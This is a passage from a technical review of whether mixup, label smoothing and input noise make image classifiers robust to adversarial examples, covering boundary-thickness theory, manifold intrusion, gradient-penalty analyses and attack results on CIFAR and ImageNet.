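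The theorem also applies only to networks that classify all the unblended training images correctly. Large networks often do, but the theorem doesn't cover test images or compare mixup with plain training.

Finally, the protection covers only small attacks. Zhang, Deng and colleagues say so, and suggest combining mixup with adversarial training to resist larger ones. They associate small attacks with single-step ones, although an attack's size and its number of steps are separate. The bound applies to every perturbation within its radius, even one found by a hundred steps of PGD, and to none beyond it. Their attack test used only FGSM, on 1,000 photographs of house numbers. The network trained with mixup did better than the one without, but a test with a single-step attack can't show whether the theorem explains the gain.

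### Boundary thickness

A different line of theory looks at how gradually the network's probabilities change from one class to another. Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, take an image x₁ that the network puts in class i and a point x₂ that it puts in class j. Let g(x) be the probability of class i minus that of class j. Boundary thickness is the average length of the part of the line between x₁ and x₂ on which g lies between two chosen values, a and b:

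thickness = average of ‖x₁ − x₂‖₂ · ∫₀¹ 1[a < g(t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₂) < b] dt.

The bracket is 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. In the main measurements, a is 0, b is 0.75, x₁ is a random training image, and x₂ is an adversarial example made from it. For two classes, the measured quantity is the distance over which the probability of the original class falls from 87.5% to 50%.

They illustrate the danger of thin boundaries with a chessboard of points in two classes, placed in a 100-dimensional space. The squares are 0.6 apart, which leaves room for a thick boundary if a classifier learns the chessboard pattern. The researchers then shifted each square slightly up or down in a third dimension. Once the shift was large enough, though still under 0.1, the network abruptly switched to separating the classes along the third dimension, where the gap is too narrow for a thick boundary and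 a tiny move changes the answer.

Thickness has a weakness as a measure of robustness, because it can increase without the boundary moving. In a linear classifier with weights w, for example, the thickness is ln 7/‖w‖₂, or about 1.95/‖w‖₂, provided the line is long enough to include both values of g. Halving all the logits therefore doubles the thickness but leaves the boundary where it was. Mixup's soft labels could have a similar effect, because they discourage confident answers.

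Yang and colleagues proved that mixup is ideal for boundary thickness if the network fits every blend exactly. Halfway between a cat and a dog, such a network gives each class a probability of 0.5, and g falls at a constant rate from 1 to −1 along the line. If that range is divided into equal bands, each band covers the same length of line, and no other pattern makes the thinnest band thicker. The proof does not cover networks that fit the blends only approximately, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the result still holds for them. They also note that a score that swings between the classes several times could be just as thick on this measure but easier to attack. Measuring towards an adversarial example instead of another training image is meant to avoid that problem.

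Yang and colleagues found that mixup thickened the boundary in practice. Across several kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10, boundaries were thickest with mixup, thinner with ordinary training, and thinnest without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Accuracy on images with common defects such as noise and blur followed the same order. Among adversarially trained networks, thickness also tracked robust accuracy, more closely than the estimated distance to the boundary did. But those networks varied in settings such as weight decay and learning rate, and none were trained with mixup.

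Noisy mixup is designed to thicken the boundary further. With some probability, it replaces one of the two images in a blend with random noise, whose label is an extra class, "NONE". This differs from adding noise to photographs because the network has to recognise noise as a class of its own. The attack results for a ResNet-18 are averages over three training runs. The white-box attack was PGD with 20 steps, and the black-box attack used adversarial examples made against a different network at ε = 8/255.

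| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, mixup | CIFAR-10, noisy mixup | CIFAR-100, mixup | CIFAR-100, noisy mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96.0 | 94.4 | 78.3 | 72.2 |
| Common image defects | 78.5 | 83.6 | 51.3 | 52.5 |
| Black-box attack | 46.3 | 78.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |
| PGD, ε = 4/255 | 6.3 | 25.7 | 0.1 | 6.7 |
| PGD, ε = 6/255 | 3.2 | 16.2 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 2.0 | 11.7 | 0.0 | 1.5 |

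Mixup thickened the boundary, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 2.0% at the usual ε when the attacker could see the network's weights. Noisy mixup raised this to 11.7%, far below the 45.8% that the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept under 20 steps of PGD at the same ε. Noisy mixup helped much more against the black-box attack, which used another network's adversarial examples, raising accuracy from 46.3% to 78.0%.

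### What adversarial training does to the boundary

For comparison, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how a defence that works changes the boundary. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one that had trained on adversarial examples up to an ℓ2 length of 0.5. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that reached the boundary, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on through 50 directions. The shortest perturbations gave these accuracies:

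| Length of perturbation (ℓ2) | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 90.83% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 86.29% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 79.93% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 65.4% |
| 1 | 0% | 36.33% |
| 2 | 0% | 2.72% |

For the ordinary network, the boundary was slightly more than 0.1 away from the median image. Adversarial training increased this distance to between 0.5 and 1. The ordinary network was also vulnerable in more than one direction. Perturbations of length 0.25 in the tenth direction still reduced its accuracy to 10.48%.

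Adversarial training also flattened the boundary, both near adversarial examples and between pairs of test images. Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary's curvature at the points they had found, using networks with smooth units because the second derivatives of ReLU networks are of no use for this. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the architecture did.

They did not measure a network trained with mixup, but the earlier PGD results allow a rough comparison. Against perturbations at ε = 4/255, which have a Euclidean length of at most 0.87, the mixup network of Yang and colleagues kept 6.3% accuracy. The adversarially trained network kept 36.33% against a larger set, perturbations of length 1 in any direction. The networks and attacks differ, but a gap this large suggests that adversarial training moves the boundary much farther from the images than mixup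 does.

### When blends collide with real images

The thickness proof requires the classifier to fit every blend exactly, which may be impossible. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, show that an even blend of a handwritten 1 and a handwritten 5 can look like an 8. Mixup labels it half 1 and half 5, and gives no weight to 8. They call this manifold intrusion, where the manifold is the set of all valid images, each with a single correct class. If a blend of two classes matches a valid image, no classifier can give that image both its correct label and the blended one.

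Suppose the blend and a real 8 coincide exactly and appear equally often in training. Cross-entropy is then lowest when the network predicts the average of the two labels, which is 0.5 for 8 and 0.25 each for 1 and 5. The network still classifies the image as an 8, but the logit margin is only ln 2, about 0.7, and with enough additional blends the classification would change. A collision can therefore pull the boundary towards real images, when a defence needs it to be farther from them.

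Guo and colleagues argue that collisions make networks underfit, and they found that mixup sometimes raised the error on clean images. Mixup reduced the error on the full CIFAR-10 dataset from 5.53% to 4.24%, but raised it from 7.68% to 7.88% with only a fifth of the training images. It also raised the error on MNIST, from 0.52% to 0.57%, and on a version of ImageNet with smaller images, from 53.00% to 54.89%. These increases are consistent with collisions, but strong regularisation can cause underfitting even without collisions.

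Guo and colleagues' remedy, AdaMixUp, learns which mixing weights are safe for each pair of images. One network sets a range of weights, and a second is trained to distinguish the blends from real images. If the second network can't distinguish them, training changes the range to avoid such collisions. AdaMixUp lowered the error on CIFAR-10 to 3.52%, or to 3.83% without the second network. The difference was larger on CIFAR-100, where the error was 20.97% with the second network and 24.75% without it. The ranges learned for CIFAR-10 were narrow, on average from about 0.48 to 0.51. Nearly even blends of two photographs are easy to distinguish from a real photograph, so exact collisions are probably rarer in CIFAR-10 than among handwritten digits. Guo and colleagues ran no attacks, so their results don't show how much collisions affect robustness.

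Mixup can also give the same blended image conflicting labels, as *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) describes. If images of a cat, a dog, a ship and a truck formed the corners of a square, with the cat opposite the dog, mixup would label the centre half cat and half dog when blending one pair, and half ship and half truck when blending the other. The paper's method, Local Mixup, makes such conflicts less likely by favouring blends of images that are close together. However, blending closer images moves each image less, which shrinks the three penalty terms and weakens mixup's smoothing effect.

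## Theory comparing changed labels with random changes to inputs

Random noise, like mixup and label smoothing, amounts to extra terms in the training loss, so theory can compare the three methods directly.

### Noise as a penalty on the gradient

The result for noise is much older than research on adversarial examples. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, studied networks that train on inputs with a fresh random vector added each time. The vector's entries are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If σ is small, a second-order Taylor expansion gives the average loss over the noise. The first-order changes cancel, because the noise raises the score as often as it lowers it, but the squared changes remain. For two classes and cross-entropy loss, they add

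½σ² · p(1 − p) · ‖∇f(x)‖₂²

to the ordinary loss, where f is the score and p is the probability of class 1.

The expansion also has a curvature term, like mixup's. Bishop showed that this term vanishes, to the same order, if the network is flexible enough and has enough data to predict the average label at every point. That leaves a penalty on the squared length of the gradient, which discourages steep slopes equally in all directions.

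The penalty is even but weak. For a linear score, it matches only the second-order part of the loss under an attack of Euclidean length σ. The noise vector is about σ√d long, or 55σ for a CIFAR-10 image. With σ = 8/255, the noise is about 1.7 long, similar to the largest perturbation in the usual ℓ∞ attack, but it penalises the gradient like an attack of length 0.03. This fits the MNIST test by Goodfellow and colleagues, in which training with random noise did almost nothing against FGSM.

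### What flips and crops do

Flips and crops change an image in a few chosen ways. A network trained on a cat and its mirror image, both labelled "cat", learns to give the same answer for both, a property known as invariance. But a flip changes the pixel values by a large amount, so this invariance has little to do with how steeply the network's score changes near either image.

A crop that shifts the picture slightly is more like noise. Let t be the change in the image per pixel of shift. For a small random shift τ, the same expansion gives a penalty of

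½ E[τ²] · p(1 − p) · (∇f(x)·t)²,

again without the curvature term. It restrains the slope along t and nowhere else. Horizontal and vertical shifts together cover two directions out of 3,072, which leaves an attacker all the others. Real crops shift the picture by up to four pixels, too far for the expansion to be accurate, but they still train the network only on shifted pictures.

### A wide and a narrow direction

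The mixup term R₂, from the analysis by Zhang, Deng and colleagues, has the same form as the noise penalty but weights each direction by how much the data vary along it. Suppose the data have variance v in some direction, uncorrelated with the others, and the score has slope g there. At the average training image, that direction contributes

½ E[(1 − λ)²] · v · p(1 − p) · g²

to R₂. With α = 1, the coefficient of p(1 − p)g² is v/12. For noise it is σ²/2, whatever v is. The table gives both coefficients for a wide direction, in which the data vary a lot, and a narrow one, in which they hardly vary.

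| Coefficient of p(1 − p)g² | Wide direction (v = 1) | Narrow direction (v = 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ = 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 0.083 | 0.0000083 |

Mixup penalises slope in the wide direction about 17 times as strongly as the noise does, but slope in the narrow direction only 1/600 as strongly. It penalises a slope of 100 in the narrow direction no more than a slope of 1 in the wide one. With those slopes, an attacker who moves the input by 0.1 would change the score by 10 in the narrow direction and by 0.1 in the wide one. Real examples almost never stray that far in the narrow direction, where 0.1 is ten standard deviations, but an attacker can move an input that far.

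This comparison is derived from the two formulas, not from experiments, and it ignores mixup's other two terms, R₁ and R₃. R₁ is zero at the average image. At other images, its effect on a slope is proportional to the image's distance from the average in that direction, so it is also small in narrow directions. R₃ is zero for a linear score. Both formulas assume small moves, which is a poor assumption for mixup.

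### Mixup as shrinking, smoothing and noise

Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, divided mixup up differently, in a way that connects it to both label smoothing and noise. Let c be the average share of the larger image in a blend, which is 0.75 for α = 1. They proved that mixup is exactly equivalent to replacing each training example with

x̃ = r̄ + c(x − r̄), with label ỹ = ȳ + c(y − ȳ),

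and then adding random perturbations with mean zero to both the image and the label. Here r̄ is the average image and ȳ the average label.

The formula for ỹ is label smoothing. If all K classes are equally common, it equals (1 − s)y + s/K, where the smoothing factor s is 1 − c. For α = 1, s is 0.25, so with ten classes a cat photograph gets a label of 0.775 for cat and 0.025 for each other class. For α = 0.2, s is about 0.1, the value that Szegedy's group used on ImageNet.

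The perturbation of the image is noise that varies more in directions where the data varies more. At the average image, with α = 1, the noise's variance in any direction is a twelfth of the data's. In the example above, the noise's standard deviation would be 0.29 in the wide direction and 0.0029 in the narrow one, compared with 0.1 in both for ordinary noise.

Mixup changes the label along with the image, so a blend that moves towards a dog also gets a label that moves towards "dog". Ordinary noise pulls the model's gradient with respect to the input towards zero, but Carratino and colleagues found that mixup pulls it towards the slope of a linear model fitted to the training data. This gives little protection along a narrow direction that separates the classes well, because a linear model needs a steep slope to use that direction.

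They also identified how softened labels and moved inputs help each other. Mixup's softened labels keep the network from becoming so confident that the gradient penalty fades. The same reasoning applies to label smoothing combined with noise. In a two-class problem with s = 0.1, the target probability is 0.95, so p(1 − p) is about 0.048, compared with 0.001 for a network that has reached p = 0.999. This may explain why Shafahi and colleagues saw a large gain on MNIST only when they combined smoothing and noise.

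Carratino and colleagues tested their expansion on real images by training LeNet, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 with the approximate loss. They left out the loss's curvature term because it made training unstable. The network's training and test results closely followed those of ordinary mixup. This is better evidence for the Taylor approach than the toy data of Zhang, Deng and colleagues, but it covers only loss and clean accuracy.

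Mixup and noise differ most clearly in linear models trained with squared error. Carratino and colleagues proved that the best such model is the same with mixup as with the original data. Label smoothing shrinks the differences between the class scores but leaves the boundary in place. Noise moves the boundary because it adds σ² to the data's variance in every direction, which makes small differences unreliable in directions where the data vary little.

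### Soft labels and the least variable feature

In *For Better or For Worse?*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) studied which features a classifier learns to use. In their model, every input has a low-variance feature and a high-variance feature, each made up of several coordinates. The low-variance feature could be a fixed background, and the high-variance feature an object that looks different in each picture. The two classes have labels y = ±1, and the inputs average to zero. A linear classifier puts weights w_L on the low-variance feature and w_H on the high-variance one.

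Their theorem for weight decay assumes that the high-variance feature separates the classes better. For every unit vector u that uses only low-variance coordinates, there must be a unit vector v that uses only high-variance coordinates and satisfies

y(v·x) > y(u·x)

for almost every example. Ordinary cross-entropy with any positive amount of weight decay then leads to ‖w_H‖² ≥ ½‖w‖², so at least half of the squared weight is on the high-variance feature. The same is true of the support vector machine solution that training without weight decay approaches on separable data.

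The theorems for label smoothing and mixup don't need this assumption. They require y·x to have a nonzero average in the low-variance coordinates, so that these coordinates carry some information about the class, and to vary by at least a fixed amount in every high-variance direction. For any smoothing factor strictly between 0 and 1, the length of w_H is at most proportional to the variance of y·x in the low-variance coordinates. As that variance approaches zero, the classifier stops using the high-variance feature. The same bound holds for mixup with any symmetric distribution of λ that produces real blends.

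For example, suppose the low-variance feature is always exactly 0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, while the high-variance feature ranges from 1 to 3 in one class and from −3 to −1 in the other. With s = 0.1, the smoothed loss is lowest when every example has a margin of ln 19, or about 2.9. A weight of 29 on the low-variance feature gives every example this margin, but no weight on the high-variance feature can, because the margins would differ by up to a factor of three. Weight decay instead favours the high-variance feature, because it penalises large weights and that feature needs a weight of only 1 or 2.

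The boundary is also closer to the data. Each example is 0.1 from the boundary if the classifier uses only the low-variance feature, but would be at least 1 away if it used only the high-variance feature. More generally, if the separation assumption holds, the boundary of a classifier that uses only the low-variance feature is closer to the correctly classified examples than that of some other linear classifier.

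For models of any kind, including deep networks, Chidambaram and Ge proved a weaker result. If OPT is the lowest possible loss with label smoothing, then

loss ≥ OPT + C · Σ P(y) · Var(g(x) | y),

where the sum runs over the classes, g(x) is the model's list of class probabilities, P(y) is the share of class y in the data, and C is a positive constant. Mixup has a similar bound, in which the variance is over blends of the same two classes with the same λ. A network can therefore approach the lowest loss only if it gives nearly the same output for every image of a class. The bound doesn't determine which features the network uses to do this, or how quickly its output changes away from the data.

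### Experiments with misleading cues

Chidambaram and Ge tested the theory by adding artificial cues to training data. They trained logistic regression to tell airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10, using 10,000 training and 2,000 test images. They also trained it to tell apples from aquarium fish in CIFAR-100, using 1,000 training and 200 test images. In every training image, they set the red value of the top-left pixel to 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, after rescaling each colour channel to mean 0 and variance 1. They left the test images unchanged.

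The experiment covered 20 strengths of each method, with smoothing factors up to 0.75, mixup α up to 8 and weight decay up to 0.1, and each result was averaged over five runs. Test error was high at every setting of smoothing and mixup because those classifiers relied on the marked pixel. It was significantly lower with any nonzero weight decay.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the MNIST digits faintly coloured backgrounds, with one colour per class and no colour value above 16 on the scale of 0 to 255. They reassigned the colours to different classes in the test images. A network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units produced the same pattern of results. The backgrounds had to be faint because weight decay favours the digit only if the digit is a stronger signal than the background.

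These experiments test reliance on misleading features, not resistance to small perturbations that an attacker chooses for each image, though the two can overlap. Recolouring an MNIST background changes no pixel value by more than 16/255, so if it makes the network misclassify a digit, the original image has an adversarial example within that distance.

The experiments are also weaker evidence against soft labels than they appear. The ranges for smoothing and mixup started at zero, which is plain training, and the reported error was high throughout both ranges. Weight decay clearly helped classifiers avoid the cue, but smoothing and mixup may not have made them any more dependent on it than plain training did.

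Chidambaram and Ge did not test random augmentation, which would disrupt the marked pixel but not the coloured background. The standard CIFAR-10 crop has 81 possible positions, and only one keeps the pixel in the corner. The background colour would still be visible after any crop or flip.

### Rare features

Other theorems are more favourable to mixup. In *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning*, Zou, Cao and colleagues (2023) considered images made of patches, one of which identifies the class. That patch contains a common feature in most images and a rare one in a small share ρ. The other patches contain random noise or faint copies of the common features of either class.

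They use pictures of cows to explain the difference from random augmentation. If most cows in the training data face left, flipping the pictures supplies the missing right-facing cows. But if most are brown and a few are black, flipping or rotating the pictures won't produce more black ones.

For a two-layer convolutional network, they proved that plain training learns the common features but not the rare ones. The network fits the rare training images by memorising their random noise, which doesn't help it classify new images, so its test error is at least ρ/2.01. With mixup, the test error falls almost to zero at some point during training. Some blends put a rare feature and a common one in the same patch, so updates that strengthen the network's response to the common feature also strengthen its response to the rare one.

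Chidambaram and Ge explain why this doesn't contradict their own result. In Zou and colleagues' model, the common and rare features are both fixed patterns, and only the noise varies. Mixup favours consistent patterns in both models, which helps when those patterns are real features of the class but hurts when the most consistent one is a misleading cue. The baselines also differ, since Zou and colleagues compared mixup with plain training without weight decay.

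Zou and colleagues also questioned the usual explanation of mixup, that it makes the network's output change linearly between training images. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy improved about as much as with standard mixup when they blended the labels with a different weight from the images. This gain therefore doesn't seem to require the weights to match, as the boundary-thickness proof does. They didn't test the networks against attacks, and a network that recognises more features isn't necessarily harder to fool.

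### The best boundary for clean images

*Provable Benefit of Mixup for Finding Optimal Decision Boundaries* (Oh and Yun, 2023) examines how much data a linear classifier needs. The two classes are normally distributed around μ and −μ, with covariance Σ/κ, so a larger κ separates them more. The classifier with the best clean accuracy has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. With unlimited data, both plain training and mixup learn weights in this direction.

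They proved that, when data is limited, the number of examples plain training needs grows exponentially with κ, while for mixup a number that grows with κ² is enough. When classes are well separated, few examples lie near the boundary to show where it should be, and mixup fills the gap with blends of examples. In a simulation with 500 training examples, both methods found the best direction at κ = 0.5, but only mixup came close at κ = 2.

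However, the best boundary for clean accuracy can be very fragile, because Σ⁻¹μ gives large weights to directions in which each class varies little. Suppose the class means are (1, 0.03) and (−1, −0.03), and the variances within each class are 1 and 0.0001. Training with normally distributed noise increases both variances by σ², so the theorem for plain training also covers it. Label smoothing leads to the same weights as plain training, by the theorem of Beck and colleagues. The accuracies below follow from these weights, assuming unlimited data.

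| Classifier | Wide weight : narrow weight | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under ℓ2 attack of length 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training, label smoothing or mixup | 1 : 300 | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| Noise, σ = 0.1 | 1 : 3 | 86.2% | 78.0% |
| Wide direction only | 1 : 0 | 84.1% | 81.6% |

Neither soft-label method improves on plain training here, while noise slightly lowers clean accuracy but greatly increases robustness. The noise works because its standard deviation is as large as the attack's length. To match the Euclidean length of the usual CIFAR-10 attack, σ would have to be about 1.7, which would obscure an image whose colour values run from 0 to 1.

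Moving faster towards the boundary that is best for clean inputs can even be a disadvantage. When the classes are well separated and there are too few examples, plain training produces weights near the direction of μ instead of Σ⁻¹μ. Among boundaries midway between the two class centres, the one with weights along μ is the farthest from both in Euclidean distance. Mixup would move the boundary away from that position.

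Oh and Yun found the opposite on real images. They trained VGG19 and ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and used PGD to estimate how far each image had to move to cross the boundary. The distances tended to be largest with mixup (α = 1), smaller with CutMix and smallest with plain training. Deep networks may behave differently from the linear model. But soft labels can make PGD less effective, so some of the extra distance may come from a weaker attack.

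## Attacks on models trained with mixup or label smoothing alone

Accuracy under direct attack depends on the attack's strength, as do Oh and Yun's distances to the boundary. On CIFAR-10, at an ε of about 8/255, networks trained with mixup or label smoothing but without adversarial examples have kept from 0% to 75% accuracy. Much of that range comes from differences between the attacks.

### Mixup against one step and many

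Zhang and colleagues trained three ResNet-101 networks on ImageNet, two in the ordinary way and one with mixup. In the white-box test, they attacked an ordinary network and the mixup network, each through its own gradients. In the transfer test, they made adversarial examples against one ordinary network and used them on the other two. The attacks used either one FGSM step or ten smaller steps, a basic form of PGD, and could change each colour value by up to 4 on the scale of 0 to 255. The table gives error rates. Top-5 error is the share of images whose correct class is not among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

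| Error (%) | FGSM, plain | FGSM, mixup | Ten steps, plain | Ten steps, mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, top-1 | 90.7 | 75.2 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| White-box, top-5 | 63.1 | 49.1 | 93.4 | 95.8 |
| Transferred, top-1 | 57.0 | 46.0 | 57.3 | 40.9 |
| Transferred, top-5 | 24.8 | 17.4 | 18.1 | 11.8 |

Under white-box FGSM, the mixup network classified 24.8% of images correctly and the plain network 9.3%, so Zhang and colleagues called mixup 2.7 times more robust. The advantage disappeared when the attack took ten steps. Accuracy was then 0.4% with mixup and 0.1% without, and mixup was slightly worse on top-5 accuracy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that neither network resists the ten-step attack.

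Mixup did keep its advantage against transferred examples when the attack took ten steps. ResNet-101 networks in the same paper misclassified 21% to 22% of clean images, so the ten-step attack added about 35 percentage points to the plain network's error and about 20 to the mixup network's. But the test may favour mixup, because the adversarial examples were generated on a plain network, and such examples tend to transfer best between networks trained in the same way.

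*Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* shows that accuracy on CIFAR-10 adversarial examples can depend heavily on the source network they were made against. Ten-step PGD examples made against a plain network left another plain network with 26.8% accuracy and an adversarially trained one with 69.8%. When the source was adversarially trained, the plain network had 75.1% accuracy and the adversarially trained one 58.0%. Zhang and colleagues did not use a second mixup network as the source, so their test doesn't show how mixup would perform against an attacker who copies the training method.

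The white-box pattern is the same on CIFAR-10. In the logit regularization experiments, a slightly modified mixup raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under FGSM from 6.1% to 30.8% at ε = 0.03, just below 8/255. Under PGD, accuracy was 0.5% after five steps and 0% after ten. Yang and colleagues measured a similarly low 2.0% for mixup after 20 steps.

### Variants of mixup

More elaborate blends have given similar results. *Puzzle Mix* (Kim, Choo and Song, 2020) uses a network's gradients to find the most informative regions of two images, then masks and shifts the images so that the blend keeps as many of those regions as possible. The paper compares this method with mixup, Manifold Mixup, CutMix and AugMix. AugMix is closer to random augmentation because it blends an image with randomly altered copies of itself.

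The next table again gives error rates. The FGSM attacks used ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. The large network was a Wide ResNet, and the small one was an 18-layer ResNet.

| Error (%) | CIFAR-100 clean, large network | CIFAR-100 FGSM, large network | CIFAR-100 FGSM, small network | Tiny-ImageNet FGSM, small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
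| Plain training | 21.14 | 63.92 | 88.89 | 91.85 |
| Mixup | 18.27 | 56.60 | 70.09 | 88.68 |
| Manifold Mixup | 17.40 | 60.70 | 73.09 | 89.25 |
| CutMix | 17.50 | 79.34 | 86.38 | 87.19 |
| AugMix | 20.44 | 55.59 | 76.99 | 90.00 |
| Puzzle Mix | 15.95 | 63.71 | 79.47 | 92.52 |

Mixup beat plain training in every column, but the ranking of its variants changed from column to column. CutMix had by far the highest FGSM error on the large network and the lowest on Tiny-ImageNet. Puzzle Mix had the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, yet under FGSM it did about as well as plain training on the large network and slightly worse on Tiny-ImageNet. Better clean accuracy evidently doesn't ensure robustness, even against a one-step attack.

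Kim and colleagues also ran PGD at ε = 4/255 on networks trained on CIFAR-100 and reported that Puzzle Mix was the most robust method. For this test they used a version of Puzzle Mix that adds an adversarial perturbation to each training image with probability 0.1, whereas the other methods used no adversarial perturbations in training. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the blending itself helped.

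Even with those perturbations, Puzzle Mix gave little protection. On the large network, this version had an error of 47.18% under FGSM and 90.18% under seven steps of PGD. When Kim and colleagues always used full-size perturbations in training, instead of shrinking each by a random factor, the FGSM error fell to 43.16% but the PGD error rose to 91.19%.

### Blending at test time

If mixup makes a network behave almost linearly between images, blending might also be useful when the network classifies a new image. Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019), in *Mixup Inference*, proposed replacing each input x with several blends,

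λx + (1 − λ)xₛ,

where xₛ is a random clean image, and averaging the network's outputs over all the blends. The weight λ is now a fixed number instead of a random draw.

Suppose x is a clean image x₀ plus an adversarial perturbation δ. Each blend is then λx₀ + (1 − λ)xₛ + λδ. Blending scales the perturbation by λ and applies it at a different point for each xₛ, although the attacker designed it for x₀. The clean image is scaled by λ too, but a network that is exactly linear between clean images would still give the correct class a probability of λ. With λ = 0.5, blending a clean cat photograph with images from the nine other classes would give an average probability of 0.5 for cat and about 0.06 for each of the others.

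Pang and colleagues tested two ways of choosing xₛ, either from the class that the network predicts for x or from all the remaining classes. If the network classifies a perturbed cat image as a dog, the second choice adds no dog images to the average, so it should correct more mistakes. A combined version uses the first choice to detect suspicious inputs, then blends those inputs with images from other classes.

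They first attacked the underlying ResNet-50, ignoring the blending, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and ε = 8/255. They tuned the alternative defences to have similar clean accuracy. All figures from here on are accuracies.

| Accuracy (%) of a mixup network | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change to the test image | 93.8 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 84.4 | 13.5 | 8.8 |
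| Random rotation | 82.0 | 21.8 | 18.2 |
| Random crops, better of two methods | 83.3 | 31.2 | 28.3 |
| Mixup inference, other classes | 83.9 | 26.1 | 18.3 |
| Mixup inference, combined | 82.9 | 33.7 | 30.7 |

Without changes to the test image, the mixup network's accuracy was 3.1% under an untargeted attack, which succeeds if it produces any wrong class, and no more than 1% under a targeted attack, which must produce a particular wrong class. An ideal untargeted attack would succeed at least as often as a targeted one, so the 3.1% slightly overstates the network's robustness.

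Mixup inference improved on those figures, but simple random changes to the test image did about as well. After 200 steps, random rotation matched blending in other classes, and random crops came within 2.4 points of the combined version. Mixup training did help, since the same blending gave a normally trained network only 6.1%.

These attacks give little evidence of how well the defence works against an attacker who knows about the blending. Pang and colleagues also tried attacks that took it into account, and reported that mixup inference still helped. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined that claim. According to its analysis of the code, the original attack ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations. If each perturbation fails, their average is unlikely to succeed.

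The new attack included the blending in every gradient calculation, averaged over as many blends as the defence uses, and drew fresh images at each of 50 steps. The re-examination tested the strongest network from the original paper, which combined mixup with adversarial training. Without mixup inference, that network had 42.5% accuracy under attack. With mixup inference, its accuracy was 63.4% under the attack that ignored the blending, roughly 57% under the original adapted attack, and 43.9% under the new one.

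Almost all the benefit disappeared, even though the researchers skipped further repetitions because of the computation required. They did not attack the network trained with mixup alone. But that network starts from about 3%, so mixup inference would have to work much better than it did on the stronger network to be a useful defence.

### Hopeful results for label smoothing

Label smoothing did far better than mixup in early PGD tests. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* compared three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, again at ε = 0.03. The last row shows results for SPSA, an attack that uses no gradients and estimates a direction from how the outputs change under random perturbations. Because SPSA is slow, the researchers ran it on only 1,000 images.

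| Accuracy (%) | Plain training | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4 | 86.9 | 75.8 |
| FGSM | 6.1 | 54.7 | 50.5 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 0.0 | 49.4 | 51.0 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.0 | 41.7 | 46.1 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.0 | 34.4 | 45.3 |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 0.0 | 7.2 | 45.2 |
| SPSA | 0.0 | 8.9 | 45.4 |

Against attacks of up to ten steps, label smoothing came within five points of adversarial training's accuracy. Its clean accuracy was 11 points higher, and it didn't require running attacks during training. Even slight smoothing, with a label of 0.99 for the correct class, raised accuracy under FGSM from 6.1% to 38.3%. Accuracy under PGD rose more gradually as smoothing increased.

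Most of this apparent robustness disappears in the later rows. Increasing the attack from 20 to 1,000 steps lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 0.1 points and the smoothed network's by 27.2. SPSA also found adversarial examples for more than 90% of the images tested on the smoothed network, so the shorter attacks had missed them. The researchers concluded that smoothing gives only mild protection in the worst case but makes adversarial examples much harder to find.

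The CIFAR-10 result did not hold on other datasets either. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under ten steps of PGD was 0.9% with label smoothing and 23.9% with adversarial training. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the figures were 4.4% and 39.6% at ε = 12/255. The paper also cites an earlier ImageNet experiment in which a little smoothing made a network about one point less robust.

### Changing how the attack searches

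Running PGD for a thousand steps can strengthen it, but changing its starting point or step size can work better. Mosbach and colleagues had already broken a logit-squeezed MNIST network with larger steps and many random starts. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* similarly tested label smoothing on CIFAR-10 with a wide range of attacks.

The researchers trained Wide ResNets with different smoothing factors s and attacked each with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. Accuracy rose noticeably once s exceeded 0.3 and peaked at s = 0.9, so they used 0.9 in the remaining tests. They therefore selected the network on which ordinary PGD fails most often, which is not necessarily the most robust one.

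They compared it with two adversarially trained networks. One used the standard method of Mądry and colleagues, and the other used TRADES, a variant that adds a term for the network's behaviour on clean images. The full results were:

| Attack | Accuracy (%): smoothing, s = 0.9 | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74 | 86.83 | 84.92 |
| FGSM | 67.17 | 56.88 | 64.87 |
| PGD, 10 steps of ε/5 | 64.01 | 52.32 | 56.12 |
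| PGD, 20 steps of ε/10 | 74.83 | 51.24 | 55.09 |
| PGD, 40 steps of ε/20 | 73.15 | 51.14 | 55.89 |
| PGD on the logit margin, 20 steps | 74.10 | 50.73 | 53.69 |
| MultiTargeted, 18 restarts | 25.02 | 50.34 | 52.55 |
| APGD-CE, 100 steps | 6.86 | 49.35 | 53.15 |
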